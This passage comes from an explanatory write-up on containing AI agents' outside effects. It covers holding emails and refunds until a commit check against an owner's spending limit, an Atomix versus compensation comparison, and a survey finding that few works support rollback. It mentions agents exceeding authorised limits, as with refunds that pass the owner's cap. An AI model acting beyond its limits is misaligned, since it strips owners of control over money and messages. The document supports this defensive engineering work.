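If T fails the check, the system discards its local changes and sends nothing. This also deals with part of the problem from the start of this section. If the agent had proposed all ten refunds in one task, the system could have calculated the $5,000 total before any money moved, but it would still have needed the owner's limit to determine that $5,000 was too much.

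*Atomix* (2026) compares the two approaches in a workflow that includes sending an email. The researchers abandoned the workflow for five reasons, with 100 trials of each. Compensation allowed unwanted emails for four of the five reasons, while Atomix, which held emails until the commit, allowed none. Both delivered all 500 emails that should have been sent. Two older methods also prevented every unwanted email, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

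Holding effects back has limits. While a request is still being held, the agent can't use the provider's confirmation in its next step, and a shop can't hold a month of refunds until it knows the total. A task that pays through two companies still needs two requests, and one can fail after the other has succeeded. Once an effect has been released, Cordon can only record it for audit or try to compensate for it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined 435 works. Only 27 provided any way to roll back, and none tested whether an agent could reverse a tool's outside effects after its authority had lapsed.
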